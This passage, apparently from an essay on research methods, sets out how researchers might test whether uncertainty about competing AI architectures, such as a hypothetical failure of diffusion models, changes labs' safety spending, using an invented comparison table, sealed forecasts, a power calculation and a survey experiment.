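The failure of a rival design would be a cleaner test. Suppose diffusion models, after several promising years, stop improving no matter how much computing power their developers use. Labs that took them seriously would become much surer that the current approach will win, but the failure would not make anyone's models more dangerous.

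The three cases about hedging then imply different changes in safety spending at a lab that had taken diffusion seriously. Spending should fall if uncertainty had been raising it, and rise if the lab had been postponing safeguards until it knew which approach would win. If hedging mainly affects which risks labs study, total spending should stay about the same, but some of it should move from portable work to work specific to language models.

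Researchers would compare this lab with one that had never expected much of diffusion, to control for laws and other events that affected the whole industry. The numbers here are invented.

| Lab | Chance it gave diffusion before the failure | Safety computing before | Safety computing after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| B | 5% | 50 | 55 | +5 |

Lab B's increase of 5 is an estimate of what would have happened at lab A anyway. The remaining 10 of lab A's increase would be the effect of its greater certainty, which would support the view that uncertainty had been holding its spending back. But lab A would also have spare chips after closing its diffusion project, and might have given some of them to its safety teams. If the extra computing went mostly to safeguards for language models, the lab had probably been waiting to learn which approach would win. If it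 went to every kind of safety work, the spare chips are the more likely reason.

The researchers would need a record of what each lab believed before the event, because managers who have just seen a design fail tend to remember having doubted it. Every three months, each lab's research leaders could give their odds to an outside evaluator, who would keep them sealed. The evaluator could also record both safety staff and safety spending, so that shifting money from staff to chips would not look like an increase in safety investment.

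The researchers would also need to collect data over a long period. Suppose safety's share of computing varies from one fortnight to the next with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With one reading before the event and one after, a lab's share would have to change by about 5.5 points to be distinguishable from normal variation at the usual 95 percent level. That is nearly all of Anthropic's 6 percent. With a year of fortnightly readings on each side, a change of 1.1 points would be enough if each reading were independent of the last. Training runs can last for months, so in practice the researchers would need longer.

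Even perfect records would cover only a handful of frontier labs, and an accident at one of them during the study could affect spending more than everything else combined. Researchers could avoid this problem by describing an imaginary lab to several hundred research managers, varying the odds on each design at random, and asking each manager how to divide the safety budget. Random assignment would rule out differences in law, founders and recent accidents as explanations. But the budget would be imaginary, and managers might be more generous with it than they are with their own labs' chips.
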